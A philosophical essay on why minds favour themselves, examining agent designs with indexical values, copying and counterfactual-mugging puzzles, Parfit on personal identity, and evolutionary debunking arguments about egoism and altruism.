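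In the narrowing design, the agent's utility function changes as it makes observations. The agent starts out caring about everyone, and after each observation it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same one. Suppose there are eight newborns in a hospital. Mara and three others see a bright room, so she stops caring about the four in dark rooms. She then hears a bell that only one of those three also hears, so she now cares only about that baby and herself. When she alone feels a draught, she cares only about herself. If every observation halved the group, 33 observations would be enough to single out one person from eight billion.

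All three designs end with a weight of 0 on everybody else, whereas the actual Mara gives a stranger 0.02. A designer could add fixed weights for other people to any of the three designs, so they offer an explanation only of why the largest weight is on oneself.

The perception-based design also leaves out something people want for themselves. One of Wei Dai's readers said he could care about the number of ducks in a pond near his childhood home rather than how many he *thought* were there, since otherwise he would just drug himself. Mara can likewise want her friends to actually like her. If she would refuse a drug that only made her believe they did, her wish is about herself, but not only about her perceptions.

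### How a mind could refer to itself

Several readers denied that the missing description was much of a mystery. One pointed out that a mind can refer to itself without describing itself. For example, a number stored in a computer's memory may give the position of some data in a file. The same number would lead to different data on another computer, but it would still lead to the same data if the whole computer were moved to another room. In a brain, "me" could work like this, picking out whichever person the brain is in. Genes could then build the same kind of pointer in every baby, and each baby would favour itself.

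Another reader said that people feel only their own pleasures and pains, so they naturally come to care about those. On this view, the puzzle was why people care about pains they can't feel. The toy reward model of hugs gave a similar result. Wei Dai replied that this was his perception-based design, and that it led to problems he didn't know how to solve.

A third reader suggested that an infant first forms the concept of a person, which applies to herself and to others. She then learns concern for each at a rate that depends on how strongly she catches other people's emotions. If she feels their emotions a tenth as strongly as her own, she might end up with about a tenth as much concern for them as for herself. This would explain selfishness and altruism together, but Byrnes's objection to sympathy by default applies too.

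Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, answered with a model of selection. He imagined agents that, like phoenixes, each die on producing a single successor, which rules out kin selection. Each agent can spend effort to raise or lower any agent's chance of survival, and starts with random rules for doing so. After a few generations, the survivors are agents that spend all their effort on themselves, along with a few small groups whose members help one another. The groups tend to break up when a member dies or someone helps the wrong agent by mistake. Armstrong concluded that selfishness can arise from preferences that did not refer to "me".

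Wei Dai replied that he had assumed an evolutionary origin and was asking about the decision procedure. But combining the two replies gives at least part of an answer. A phoenix that wants "number 7 to survive" can pass that preference on, because its only successor can inherit the number. If a gene made a human mother favour herself by name, her children would inherit a preference for her rather than for themselves. A gene that builds a pointer works in every body that carries it, so selection should favour pointers over descriptions.

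### The copying case

A mind that favours itself by pointing has trouble when somebody copies it. Wei Dai's example is an egoist with a perception-based utility function. Suppose a machine is about to copy Mara, and one of the two resulting women will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for herself and 2 units for the other.

Before the copying, Mara cares about the pleasure she will feel. Suppose she expects to wake up as either woman with equal probability. If the chooser keeps the pleasure, Mara can expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 units. If the chooser gives it away, Mara can expect 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 unit. She therefore hopes that the chooser will be generous. But the chooser will also have a perception-based utility function, and by then she will know which woman she is. She will feel 1 unit if she keeps the pleasure and nothing if she gives it away, so she will keep it.

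Mara can foresee this and would want to change herself before the machine starts, so her values are not reflectively stable. Values or decision rules are reflectively stable if an agent that examined them by its own standard would not change them. The narrowing design fails in the same way. Before the copying, Mara cares about both future women because they share every observation she has made. Afterwards, only one of them has seen the offer, and she stops caring about the other. A fixed description avoids the problem. If it covers both women, the chooser gives the pleasure away, as Mara wanted. If it covers only the woman who keeps Mara's original body, both copies want that woman to have as much as possible, as Mara did before the copying.

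In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study a more general form of this problem. They examine when agents keep their properties over time and sketch some basic results for agents that maximise expected utility.

People already disagree with their future selves without being copied. LessWrong's *updateless decision theory* gives the example of hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward is inversely proportional to the delay. Suppose Mara divides the amount by the number of weeks she must wait. A year ahead, she prefers $150 in week 53 to $100 in week 52, because 150/53 is 2.8 and 100/52 is 1.9. When the $100 is one week away, its value is 100 and the value of the $150 is 75, so she prefers the $100, a choice her earlier self would have liked to prevent.

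Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, thinks it is always sensible to commit in advance to caring about one's copies, and that failing to do so is irrational. Wei Dai was less sure that the problem had been solved. In 2023 he listed it among the open problems of decision theory, because people seem to have indexical values and the theory he had developed assumes that an agent has none.

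Kosoy's advice seems right for somebody about to step into the machine, but it doesn't lead very far towards altruism. Mara's earlier self has a selfish reason to want the copies to care about each other, since she expects to be one of them. She has no such reason to want them to care about Ahmed, because she doesn't expect to be him. If Mara were an egoist and took the advice, she would come to favour herself and any future copies of herself, which in ordinary life, where there are no copies, is the same as favouring herself.

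### Counterfactual mugging

Wei Dai tests the designs on another case, from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts choices perfectly and never lies, tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks Mara for $100. On heads it gives her $10,000, but only if she would have paid the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega is asking for the money.

Before the toss, someone who would pay can expect to gain 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and someone who would refuse can expect to gain nothing. So a selfish Mara would want, before the toss, to be someone who pays. But now that the coin has landed tails, paying would only make her $100 poorer.

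Opinions differ on what she should do. The LessWrong entry on the case reports Yudkowsky's argument that most people would say yes if Omega regularly asked them such things. Nesov observes that the forum's slogan "Rationalists should win" could support refusing. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, the two standard decision theories both recommend refusing. Causal decision theory considers only an action's effects, and paying can't bring about the $10,000 once the coin has landed tails. Evidential decision theory considers what an action is evidence for, and Mara already knows she won't receive the prize.

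Updateless decision theory (UDT), Wei Dai's own proposal, recommends paying. An agent that follows UDT uses its initial probabilities to choose a single policy for everything it might observe, and keeps to that policy whatever it sees. By those probabilities, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth nothing.

The perception-based and narrowing agents both refuse. After seeing tails, the perception-based agent gives the heads world a probability of 0, and the narrowing agent stops caring about the Mara who would have seen heads, because her observation differs from the agent's own.

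| Design | Before copying, wants the chooser to | After copying, the chooser | After tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception-based | Give 2 units | Keeps 1 unit | Refuses to pay |
| Fixed description that covers both copies, with UDT | Give 2 units | Gives 2 units | Pays |
| Narrowing | Give 2 units | Keeps 1 unit | Refuses to pay |

Readers questioned whether AIXI belongs in the perception-based row. No computer could run AIXI, and the worlds it considers are all ones a computer could simulate, so none of them contains AIXI. This makes it unclear how to explain to AIXI that Omega has predicted its choice. Wei Dai answered with a simpler agent that starts with two possible worlds, each with a probability of 0.5. When this agent learns that the coin landed tails, it raises the probability of the tails world to 1 and keeps its money.

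Another suggestion was that the agent should count its gains in parallel worlds where the coin landed heads. A reader replied that Omega could use a very distant digit of pi instead of a coin. The digit is the same in every world, so no world would contain a lucky Mara, but someone who didn't know the digit would still do better in expectation by being disposed to pay.

In a symmetrical version, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if Mara would have paid had it landed the other way. People who pay always end up $9,900 ahead, and people who refuse get nothing. This is a strong argument for paying, because nobody has to accept a loss in one case for the sake of the other. One can still ask why somebody who cares only about possibilities that remain open has made a mistake.

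*reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats such choices as cooperation with one's past self. On this view, Mara has no selfish reason to pay after tails, but she might pay out of loyalty to her past self, who before the toss would have wanted her to.

The mugging is weaker evidence about selfishness than the copying case. A perfect altruist who planned to give all her winnings to famine relief would want, before the toss, to be someone who pays. After tails, she would see that paying takes $100 from the hungry and gives them nothing. If she updated on the coin as most people do, she would refuse too, so the instability comes from updating, regardless of what the money is for. In the copying case, an altruist who gives both copies equal weight prefers the larger benefit before and after, and only the egoist changes her mind.

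### Freezing or rewinding selfish values

Wei Dai thinks it plausible that people are perception-based or narrowing agents, or that they once were and have since turned themselves into agents with a fixed description. A narrowing AI would make this change because it judges its decision rule by that same rule, and it would best satisfy its present values by keeping them from changing. It would freeze them by replacing "me" with a permanent description of whoever it cares about now.

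People can also judge themselves by something Wei Dai calls "normativity" or "philosophy", which he finds mysterious. A person might decide that her values should not have changed in response to her observations at all, and rewind them. In the hospital example, rewinding by one observation would make Mara care again about the baby who heard the same bell. Rewinding by two would restore her concern for everyone who saw a bright room. Rewinding completely would restore equal concern for all eight, so she would no longer be selfish.

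One argument for rewinding is that Mara stopped caring about four babies when she saw that her room was bright, and it is hard to see why the lighting should bear on how much their pain matters. She had learned only where she was, nothing about the babies. But by her current values, the adult Mara has little reason to rewind, since the person she cares about most would lose by it. Wei Dai also mentions the option of keeping an unstable way of deciding because one values not having a mind that is too alien. He doesn't choose among these options, and concludes that selfishness may raise "just as many difficult philosophical problems as altruism".

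The case for rewinding Mara's values to universal concern also depends on her having started with it. If she began as a perception-based agent, rewinding would give her a baby's desire for milk and warmth, which is not altruistic. Wei Dai gave the narrowing agent an initial concern for everyone "for concreteness", as one way to specify a design, and did not offer evidence that babies start that way.

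One reader suggested a different interpretation, in which the narrowing agent is like an AI that has a goal but incomplete information about what the goal is. From the beginning, such an agent would want the good of whoever it turns out to be. In the hospital, it would give each baby a 1/8 probability of being itself, and therefore an eighth of its concern. It would make the same choices as an altruist who gives each baby a weight of 1, because dividing every weight by 8 doesn't change which option is best. But its motive would be egoistic. Learning which baby it was from the bright room, the bell and the draught wouldn't change what it wanted, so it would have no earlier altruism to recover.

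Someone designing an idealisation would therefore have to know whether Mara's observations changed her values or informed her about what she already valued. Her behaviour can't show which happened, because both agents would act alike at every step.

### Whether other people seem less real

Another commenter doubted that our values are selfish at all. Perhaps, they suggested, people care about everyone's experiences but assume without noticing that other people's are not "real" in quite the same way as their own. Selfishness would then be a mistake about the world, and an idealised agent, who makes no such mistakes, would be an altruist.

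In the earlier notation, Mara's concern for a stranger is wq, where w is the weight she gives his welfare and q is her confidence that he can feel. Her concern of 0.02 came from a w of 0.02 and a q of 1, but a w of 1 and a q of 0.02 would give the same result. Before any correction, she would act the same in either case. If she came to believe fully in the stranger's distress, she would still give it a weight of 0.02 in the first case, but in the second she would give it as much weight as her own.

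Mara doesn't seem to have a q of 0.02. If she thought there was only a 2% chance that a stranger felt anything, she would be surprised when he cried out at the dentist's and would see little point in giving him an anaesthetic. A defender of the diagnosis can reply that the doubt is implicit and doesn't affect her predictions. The commenter imagined a machine like this. It wants staples but acts on an isolated belief that whatever makes more paperclips also makes more staples, so anyone watching it would say that it wanted paperclips.

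The commenter thought that, at least in some cases, deciding what such a machine "really" wants would take a human moral judgement. The same might be true of people. Neuroscientists could find results that favoured either description of Mara, but somebody would first have to decide which results count as evidence of a hidden belief and which as evidence of a value. Another reader replied that thoughts are about as hard to find in a description of the brain as values are. If so, the diagnosis is no easier to confirm than the ordinary view that people are partly selfish.

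It probably explains part of the gap. Mara may know that a famine is killing people and still be shaken when she meets a survivor, although she learns nothing she would have denied the day before. But she can also sit beside Ahmed, be vividly aware that his tooth hurts as much as hers, and want the only painkiller for herself. In that case she has no obvious false belief left to correct.

### Whether "selfish" has a single meaning

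It may also be unclear what a selfish agent wants once copies are possible. Armstrong (2011) proposed a decision theory for problems in which people must reason from the fact that they exist, and his results depended on whether those people were selfish or altruistic. A later post, *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, tests the selfish case with an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In an otherwise empty world, a machine tosses a coin and creates one person on heads or two on tails, in separate and indistinguishable cells. It offers each person a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. What is the most a selfish person should pay for the ticket?

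Call the two people who might exist Jack and Roger. Suppose the machine is equally likely to create either of them on heads, and that Jack doesn't care about worlds without Jack. If both would buy the ticket at price x, there is a probability of 0.25 that he is alone and loses x, a probability of 0.25 that he never exists, and a probability of 0.5 that the coin lands tails and he gains 1 − x. The total is

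0.25(−x) + 0.25(0) + 0.5(1 − x) = 0.5 − 0.75x,

so he should buy at any price below 2/3 of a dollar.

But Jack and Roger are exactly alike, so Jack might say that whoever exists on heads is him in every way he cares about. On this view, he loses x with probability 0.5 and gains 1 − x with probability 0.5. His expected gain is 0.5 − x, so he should pay at most half a dollar.

Armstrong had earlier endorsed the lower price. In 2014 he concluded that neither answer is correct, because "selfish" only partly describes what an agent values. The word works well for people who live a single life from birth to death, and the two Jacks would agree about everything in such a life. But it doesn't determine what they should want when a machine can make duplicates. Armstrong compared describing an agent as selfish to defining a human as a featherless biped.

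A reader thought this went too far. People who agree that sparrows, crows and pigeons are birds may still argue about whether a penguin is one, but that doesn't show that both answers are equally good. The same could be true of selfishness. Still, an extrapolation that freezes Mara's self-concern has to replace "me" with some description, and its designers would need a reason for choosing it. If the description is too exact, it will exclude Mara as she will be in ten years, and if it is too loose, it may include people who merely resemble her.

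### When the self drops out of the picture

In 2012 Wei Dai connected this difficulty with what Peter de Blanc had called an ontological crisis. An agent has one when it adopts a better model of the world and its goals refer to things that the new model doesn't contain. Wei Dai's example is a robot that collects spare change around a house. Its model of the house is made up of coins, furniture and people. A prankster replaces this model with one based on particle physics, and the robot crashes because its utility function still takes a list of everyday objects as input.

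People ordinarily divide the world into themselves, other people and mere matter. A person can be selfish by treating what her brain labels "self" differently from the rest. Physics has no such label, so an AI that represented the world only as particles would need to learn or inherit a detailed description of the particles in its own body before it could favour itself.

Most people's values survive learning some physics. Wei Dai thought this was because people keep their everyday picture of the world and use physics only for particular jobs, so they never have to say which movements of particles are a pain or a person. One reader remarked that learning that apples are made of atoms had never made them hard to eat. Wei Dai agreed that this approach works for now, but doubted that it would still work if people could have huge numbers of copies, or merge into groups with no clear boundary between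 minds. He also took seriously the possibility that there is no principled way to translate our values into a better picture of the world, which would give some people good reason to feel that nothing matters.

An idealised Mara would face this difficulty sooner than the actual Mara, since she is supposed to have the better picture already. Even if she could recognise a toothache in that picture, she could recognise it as *hers* only if she could also say what makes the woman with the toothache in March the same person as the woman booking the dentist today.

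### Parfit on personal identity

Derek Parfit gave the best-known modern answer in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). On his view, which he called reductionism, a person's continued existence consists in facts about a brain, a body and a series of related thoughts and experiences, with no soul or further fact that makes them all hers. Once we know how the woman in March is related to Mara physically and psychologically, we know everything about whether they are the same person.

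Parfit's main argument uses a case of division. Suppose that either half of Mara's brain could support her whole mental life, and that a surgeon transplants each half into a new body. Two women wake up, both with her memories and character. They are two different people, so Mara can't be identical to both, and neither has a better claim to be her. Parfit concluded that she is neither. Yet if only one half had survived the operation, we would say that Mara had survived, and it would be odd to say that she died because both did. He inferred that identity isn't what matters in survival.

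He thought psychological connectedness and continuity are what matter. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an intention formed earlier. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. An old woman may remember her career as a lawyer but nothing of her student days, which she still remembered when she was a lawyer. She then has continuity with her student self but very little direct connection to her.

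Since connectedness comes in degrees, concern for oneself might too. If 70% of Mara's connections lasted through each decade, she would have 0.7⁴, or about 24%, of them after forty years. Parfit argued that caring less about one's distant future for this reason need not be irrational. He also considered the more extreme claim that, if reductionism is true, nobody has any reason to be specially concerned about her own future, and he thought that accepting and denying this claim were both defensible. Armstrong describes somebody who regards herself at each later moment as a new person who doesn't matter to her. She would soon die, but by her own standard this would not be a problem.

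Parfit reported that reductionism had changed his attitudes. He felt closer to other people, and cared less about the rest of his life and more about the lives of others. This shows that reductionism can weaken self-concern, but it is one person's experience, and the theory doesn't logically require the change. Roger Crisp has also used doubts about identity to argue against egoism.

An egoist can accept everything Parfit says about what persons are. She can want the good of whoever will be psychologically connected to her as she is now, rather than the good of "the same person as me". This preference is still indexical, since Ahmed could share it and want something different. It may explain self-concern better than identity does. Armstrong points out that selection would have favoured people who cared about their future selves, because a person's present choices affect her own future more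 than they affect anyone else's, including an identical twin's. A brain would not have needed a theory of identity to produce this concern.

Reductionism doesn't make the egoist's values stable either. Before the copying, Mara has forward connections to both women and wants the chooser to give the other woman 2 units of pleasure rather than keep 1 for herself. Afterwards, the chooser keeps the 1 unit, because her memories and intentions will continue in her own future and not in the other woman's. If she cared about psychological similarity instead, and so gave the other woman's pleasure a weight of s, she would give the 2 units away whenever 2s was greater than 1.

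Ahmed may be much like Mara, but he doesn't remember her childhood and won't carry out her plans. An egoist who cares about those connections can agree that no deep fact separates her from Ahmed and still take the tablet.

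## Deciding whether an origin can undermine a value

An egoist who takes the only tablet acts on a desire, and a desire can't be true or false. But she may also believe that she is right to take it because her pain matters more than Ahmed's. That belief could be false, so she can ask whether the way she formed it gives her any reason to trust it. A debunking argument concludes that a belief or value has lost its justification because of the process that produced it. Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, finds arguments of this kind in disputes about colour, free will, mathematics and religion.

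### The form of a debunking argument

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the pattern in two premises and a conclusion:

1. A certain process explains why a person believes something.
2. That process does not track the truth about it.
3. So the person's belief is unjustified.

A process is truth-tracking if it tends to produce a belief because the belief is true. Mara's eyesight tracks the truth about whether it is raining, since she usually sees rain because rain is falling. Tossing a coin to decide whether it is raining doesn't track the truth, even when the result happens to be correct.

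The best-known illustration comes from Richard Joyce, a philosopher who thinks that evolution debunks all our moral beliefs. Sinclair's *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology* quotes it from Joyce's 2006 book. Suppose that one pill makes people believe Napoleon won at Waterloo and another makes them believe he lost. Mara believes he lost, then discovers that somebody once slipped her the second pill. Joyce says that her belief now belongs "on the dubious list". Her belief is true, but she has no grounds for holding it until she looks the battle up.

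To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Mara would give Napoleon's defeat a probability of 0.5 if she ignored her own opinion. She thinks she learned about the battle at school, and that a school would have taught her he lost with probability 0.9 if he did and 0.1 if he didn't. Her having the opinion then raises the probability to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 0.9. When she discovers that the opinion came from the pill, which would have given it to her whether or not he lost, the probability returns to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5), or 0.5. Since it doesn't fall below 0.5, she has gained no evidence of a French victory.

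Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, call such a discovery an undercutting defeater because it takes away the basis of a belief without supporting the opposite belief. It can undercut both sides of a dispute at once. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, imagines cult followers who disagree about why their leader is great, then learn that they think him great only because someone brainwashed them. They shouldn't resume their argument, since none of them now has a reason to think he is great.

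Unlike the pill, natural selection never gave anyone a specific opinion about, say, tax fraud. At most it produced a capacity for moral judgement and some strong leanings. Joyce responds by imagining a second pill, which makes people form beliefs about Napoleon while random events around them determine which beliefs they form. Someone who had taken this pill should distrust those beliefs too. This response works only if the influences that later shape people's moral beliefs are as unconnected with the truth as the pill was, and a moral upbringing that included some good arguments might not be.

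### How this differs from the genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from. Kahane gives the example of a suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from an agonising skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if they did, a critic of Marx would still have to find something wrong with the reasons he gave. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that isn't evidence against relativity.

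In both cases the belief can rest on reasons unrelated to its odd cause. The disease might have set Marx thinking, and he might then have found good arguments that kept him convinced. The first premise of a debunking argument must therefore make the strong claim that the process explains the belief so fully that no truth-tracking process contributed to it.

This condition is hard for a theory in physics to meet and easier for a basic value. If someone asks Mara why her own suffering is bad, she can say little except that it plainly seems bad. If selection would have made it seem bad whether or not it was, she has no other argument to offer. An origin is therefore most likely to undermine the values for which people can give the fewest reasons, and these often concern things people value for their own sake.

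The first premise is also a claim about prehistory, and many evolutionary explanations of particular judgements are guesswork. Kahane replies that a debunker doesn't need to know the exact explanation, as long as some evolutionary explanation is likely to be true. Showing that a value spread by chance instead of by selection wouldn't help its defender either, because chance is even more clearly unrelated to whether the value is correct.

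### Street's dilemma for moral realists

Moral realists believe that some things are good or right independently of what anyone values, even after full reflection. Sharon Street argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) that realists can't give a satisfactory account of how evolution shaped our values. Her premise is that selection acted on simple tendencies, such as a chimpanzee's pull towards helping another that has groomed it, and that these tendencies later strongly influenced what people judge to be good. A realist must say whether or not this influence was related to the moral truth.

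Suppose the evolutionary forces that shaped our values had nothing to do with which values are true. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides carry the boat. It might reach Bermuda, but only by extraordinary luck. Because people could have valued so many other things, a realist who accepts this should conclude that most of our values are probably wrong.

A realist may answer that people can correct for selection's influence by reflecting, as they have done over the centuries in rejecting many of their ancestors' values. Street accepts that reflection has changed our values a great deal, but she points out that it works by testing some value judgements against others. If Mara decides that favouring her own town is unfair, she is relying on a judgement about fairness. If selection distorted all the judgements people began with, it also distorted the ones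 they use to test the others.

The other option is to say that selection favoured certain values because they were true. Derek Parfit suggested that selection might have given humans an ability to respond to reasons, as it gave cheetahs their speed. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and compares it with a simpler one, which she calls the adaptive link account. On this account, a value works much like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot stove. Ancestors who judged that they should return favours did return them, and so left more descendants. This explanation does not depend on whether they really ought to have returned the favours.

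Street thinks the simpler hypothesis is also clearer. An animal that fails to notice a fire gets burned, but it is hard to say what would happen to one that failed to notice an independent truth about what it ought to do. Her hypothesis also explains tendencies that many people now reject, such as treating outsiders worse than one's own group. A realist who thinks outsiders matter equally can't say this tendency spread because it was correct.

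In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) defends the second option and argues that the three main objections to it fail. But for self-concern, the simpler hypothesis seems very hard to improve on, because animals that ignored their own safety would have died young whether or not their lives had any value.

Some realists hold that goodness is identical to some natural property, as water is to H₂O. If goodness were whatever helps people cooperate, selection could have led us to recognise it, since cooperation affects survival. Street answers that the realist must still explain why we should trust our judgement that goodness is this natural property and not another, since selection influenced that judgement as well.

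### Third-factor explanations

Another reply accepts that selection did not respond to moral truths, but holds that our values could match them without luck. Two things can go together without either causing the other if a third thing explains both. In 2010 the philosopher David Enoch proposed that survival is at least somewhat good. If it is, what helps people survive is usually good too. Selection led our ancestors to value what helped them survive, so it would be no coincidence that most of their values were roughly right.

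Sinclair uses a smaller example of the same kind. Someone judges that an act of torture is wrong because it causes unwanted agony. Her evolved capacity for moral judgement and the agony together explain her judgement, without any reference to wrongness. But if the act is wrong *because* of the agony, her judgement depends on what makes it wrong. Had the act not been wrong in this way, it would not have caused the agony, and she would not have condemned it.

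The trouble with both examples is that they assume a moral truth to defend our knowledge of moral truths. Sinclair admits that this is unsettling but thinks it legitimate, because the debunker is the one who claims that an evolutionary origin makes our judgements unreliable. To resist that claim, one only has to describe how judgements with an evolutionary origin could still be reliable.

He is right about who has the burden of proof, but the reply is little use to anyone already in doubt. After learning about the pill, Mara could reason that it makes people believe Napoleon lost, that Napoleon did lose, and that the pill is therefore reliable. She should find this unconvincing until she has checked a history book. A lion capable of philosophy could reason the same way from the premise that replacing a rival's cubs with one's own is good. People who start from different values can each construct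 a third-factor explanation that supports their own.

### Reason as a general capacity

The remaining reply is that selection gave us a general ability to reason, which can discover moral truths even though it didn't evolve to do so. De Lazari-Radek and Singer rely on this reply to defend universal benevolence. *Tracking the Moral Truth* argues that individual organisms could have evolved a capacity to track moral truth even though selection itself does not track it.

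Shafer-Landau (2012), in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge*, observes that evolution made chemists' brains possible without pushing people towards some chemical beliefs and away from others. This origin therefore doesn't undermine those beliefs. But selection probably did push people towards caring for their children. Chemists can also correct one another by experiment, whereas a moral reasoner seems to need at least one value to start from.

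A defender of reason could look for a starting point that natural selection did not shape. Michael Huemer offers formal principles, such as the principle that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. Shafer-Landau objects that such principles do not favour any particular moral view, since an egoist and a saint could both accept them. Concern for distant peoples, kindness to small animals and speaking truth to power have more content and don't look adaptive, but Shafer-Landau warns that evolution may have produced even these indirectly.

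Cofnas considers whether reason could also have influenced our instincts through social selection. If early humans grasped some moral truths by reasoning and enforced rules based on them, later generations might have inherited intuitions that match those truths. Cofnas shows that this could have happened, but he thinks it probably didn't.

The reply from reason seems the most promising one for a realist, because it doesn't require selection to have favored values for being true. But the realist still has to explain how reasoning gets from facts about the world to a value without relying on one that selection supplied.

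### When there is no independent truth to track

Perhaps there is nothing for our values to track. Antirealists about value hold that what is good ultimately depends on what people value, or would value after reflection. They can accept all of Street's evolutionary explanations. On the version of antirealism Street sketches, what Mara has reason to do depends on which of her judgements would survive examination in light of all her others, wherever they came from. Mara can still be mistaken, because a judgement she holds today might not survive that examination.

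The second premise of a debunking argument is that the process that produced a value did not track an independent truth. Kahane points out that this complaint makes no sense if there is no such truth. Dale and Saad make a comparison with etiquette. If our ancestors had developed different attitudes to table manners, different table manners would now be polite, but nobody thinks this shows that our current views about table manners are mistaken.

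Many theories of extrapolated values are antirealist in Street's sense. Peter Railton proposed, roughly, that a person's own good is what she would want herself to want if she were fully informed. Street counts this view as antirealist because a person's good would change if her attitudes changed enough. But someone could also treat an idealised agent as an expert who is more likely to know an independent truth. That expert would face Street's dilemma, since a better-informed Mara still begins with the values that selection helped to give her.

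An antirealist of this kind avoids Street's dilemma, but could not say that humans had missed anything if they had evolved like lions and had come to approve, after full reflection, of killing a new mate's young. Street accepts that there might be no standard that shows either of two communities with different attitudes to be mistaken. Realists often find this harder to believe than any of the claims in her dilemma.

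Realists have a reason to resist the argument in the case of pain, which seems bad whatever anyone thinks of it. Street asks what they mean by pain. If it is just a sensation, a patient could take a drug that made him enjoy the feeling of his broken leg, and it would be odd to insist that the feeling was still bad. If it is a sensation that the person having it dislikes, its badness depends on that person's attitude. This second answer need not trouble a realist as much as Street suggests. Ahmed's toothache may be bad only because he dislikes it, but Mara could still have a reason to relieve it, whatever she values.

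### Three ways an origin can still matter

Even if Mara's values are attitudes that no independent fact makes correct or incorrect, learning where they came from could give her reason to change some of them.

A value may presuppose something false. *Debunking morality* (Lillehammer, 2003) includes this among the ways discoveries can undermine a moral judgement. Suppose Mara gives most strangers a weight of 0.02 but people from the town across the river only 0.01, because she believes that they cheat. She then learns that the belief came from her grandfather's quarrel with a single horse dealer. Whether the townspeople cheat is an ordinary factual question, so the argument about the pill applies in full. She no longer has grounds for the belief, and if she investigates and finds them as honest as anyone else, she has no reason to keep the lower weight. But if she would have given them 0.01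 even after learning that they were honest, the belief was an excuse, and correcting it won't change the weight she gives them.

The mistaken belief can also be about whether the value is justified. Mara might think it is justified to favour herself because nearly everybody favours themselves, and so many people can hardly be wrong. Parfit held that an evolutionary explanation is neutral about whether an attitude is justified, except that it removes this support, because people would have shared the attitude whether or not it was justified.

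An origin can also matter because a person cares about what influences her. Suppose Mara helps to award scholarships and learns that she scores applicants higher when they have symmetrical faces. She doesn't want faces to influence who gets the money, even if she has no false beliefs about the applicants. Knowing the cause lets her act on that wish, for example by covering the photographs. Someone choosing a portrait for her wall might respond to symmetry in the same way and be happy to keep doing so.

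A wish about one's other desires doesn't automatically override them. Ahmed, for example, might wish that children's tears didn't move him because his father laughed at him for crying. If he learns that his pity grew out of an instinct for parental care, he may see this as one more reason to suppress it. But he may be even less willing to let his father's mockery govern him, and a rule that such wishes always prevail would make him less compassionate because of that mockery. To decide whether the pity or the wish should give way, he has to consider which he would still endorse if he knew where both came from.

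The third possibility is that the value was instrumental and its purpose no longer applies. Mara used to work in a bakery and got up at four every morning. Ten years later she works in a library, still gets up at four, and thinks less of people who don't. When she remembers how the habit began, she may realise that she valued early rising only because it got the bread made. But she may also have come to love the quiet, in which case she now wants the early morning for its own sake, and it doesn't matter that she no longer works at the bakery.

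The purpose has to be one that Mara had. A taste for sugar spread because it helped people store fat when calories were scarce, and people often call this its purpose. But Mara never wanted sweet things as a means to storing fat, so her pleasure in them has not lost its point now that calories are plentiful, though she may have a separate reason to eat fewer of them. Similarly, she didn't adopt her love for her child as a way of spreading her genes, so the love would not become pointless if her child decided to have no children.

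### The objection that every value has a cause

Every value has a cause, and most of the causes are accidental. If Mara had grown up in another century, she might have cared a great deal about family honour and not at all about privacy. If not coming from a grasp of the truth counts against a value, then on the antirealist view it counts equally against every value, including whichever one makes Mara want to be rid of the others. Street similarly says that her dilemma for realism could start from any large enough causal influence on values, such as culture.

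This seems correct as an objection to debunking a value by its origin alone. Two values with the same kind of history can deserve different treatment. Selection probably helped to produce both Mara's delight in her child's company and her readiness to suspect outsiders, but she can keep the delight and fight the suspicion without inconsistency. She fights the suspicion because of what she believes about outsiders and how she wants to treat people.

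Origins are still relevant despite this objection. In the examples of the townspeople, the scholarships and the bakery, Mara used the history of a value to discover a false belief, an unwelcome influence or a purpose that no longer existed. She might never have found these by examining the value on its own. Knowing where a value came from can help us find what may be wrong with it, even if the origin itself is no reason to reject it.

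### A test for a traced value

Someone who has traced a value can ask these questions in order.

1. How good is the evidence for the history, and does it explain this value or only a similar one?
2. Do I hold the value because I think it matches a truth independent of what anyone values? If so, do I have any support for it that this history would not have produced anyway?
3. Does it depend on a factual belief? If so, is the belief true, and would I give up the value if it were false?
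4. After considering where my other wishes came from too, do I want causes of this kind not to move me?
5. Do I want this for its own sake? If I want it for some further purpose of mine, does it still serve that purpose?

A value that passes all of these questions may still be bad, but the person will need something other than its origin to show that. Mara's pity for her robot fails the third question if the robot feels nothing. Her self-concern is doubtful on the second if she thinks her own good matters more as an independent fact, because selection would have made it seem so whether or not it was true. If she merely cares more about herself, her self-concern passes the second question, and it involves no obvious false belief or lost purpose that would make it fail the third or fifth. The fourth question remains, and a contented egoist and a reluctant one could answer it differently.

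## Checking whether the argument undermines selfishness and spares altruism

If Mara believes it is an independent fact that her own good matters more than other people's, knowing how selection shaped her gives her a reason to doubt it. That doubt would lead her to altruism only if the rival belief, that everyone's good matters equally, were less vulnerable to the same doubt. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that it is, and that this solves a problem Sidgwick could not solve.

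### Sidgwick's dualism of practical reason

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick looked for self-evident principles of action. A principle is self-evident if understanding it is enough to justify believing it. He thought one such principle was universal benevolence, which requires a person to give anyone else's good as much weight as her own, except where it is smaller or harder to bring about. He also accepted a principle of prudence, that a smaller good now is not preferable to a larger one later.

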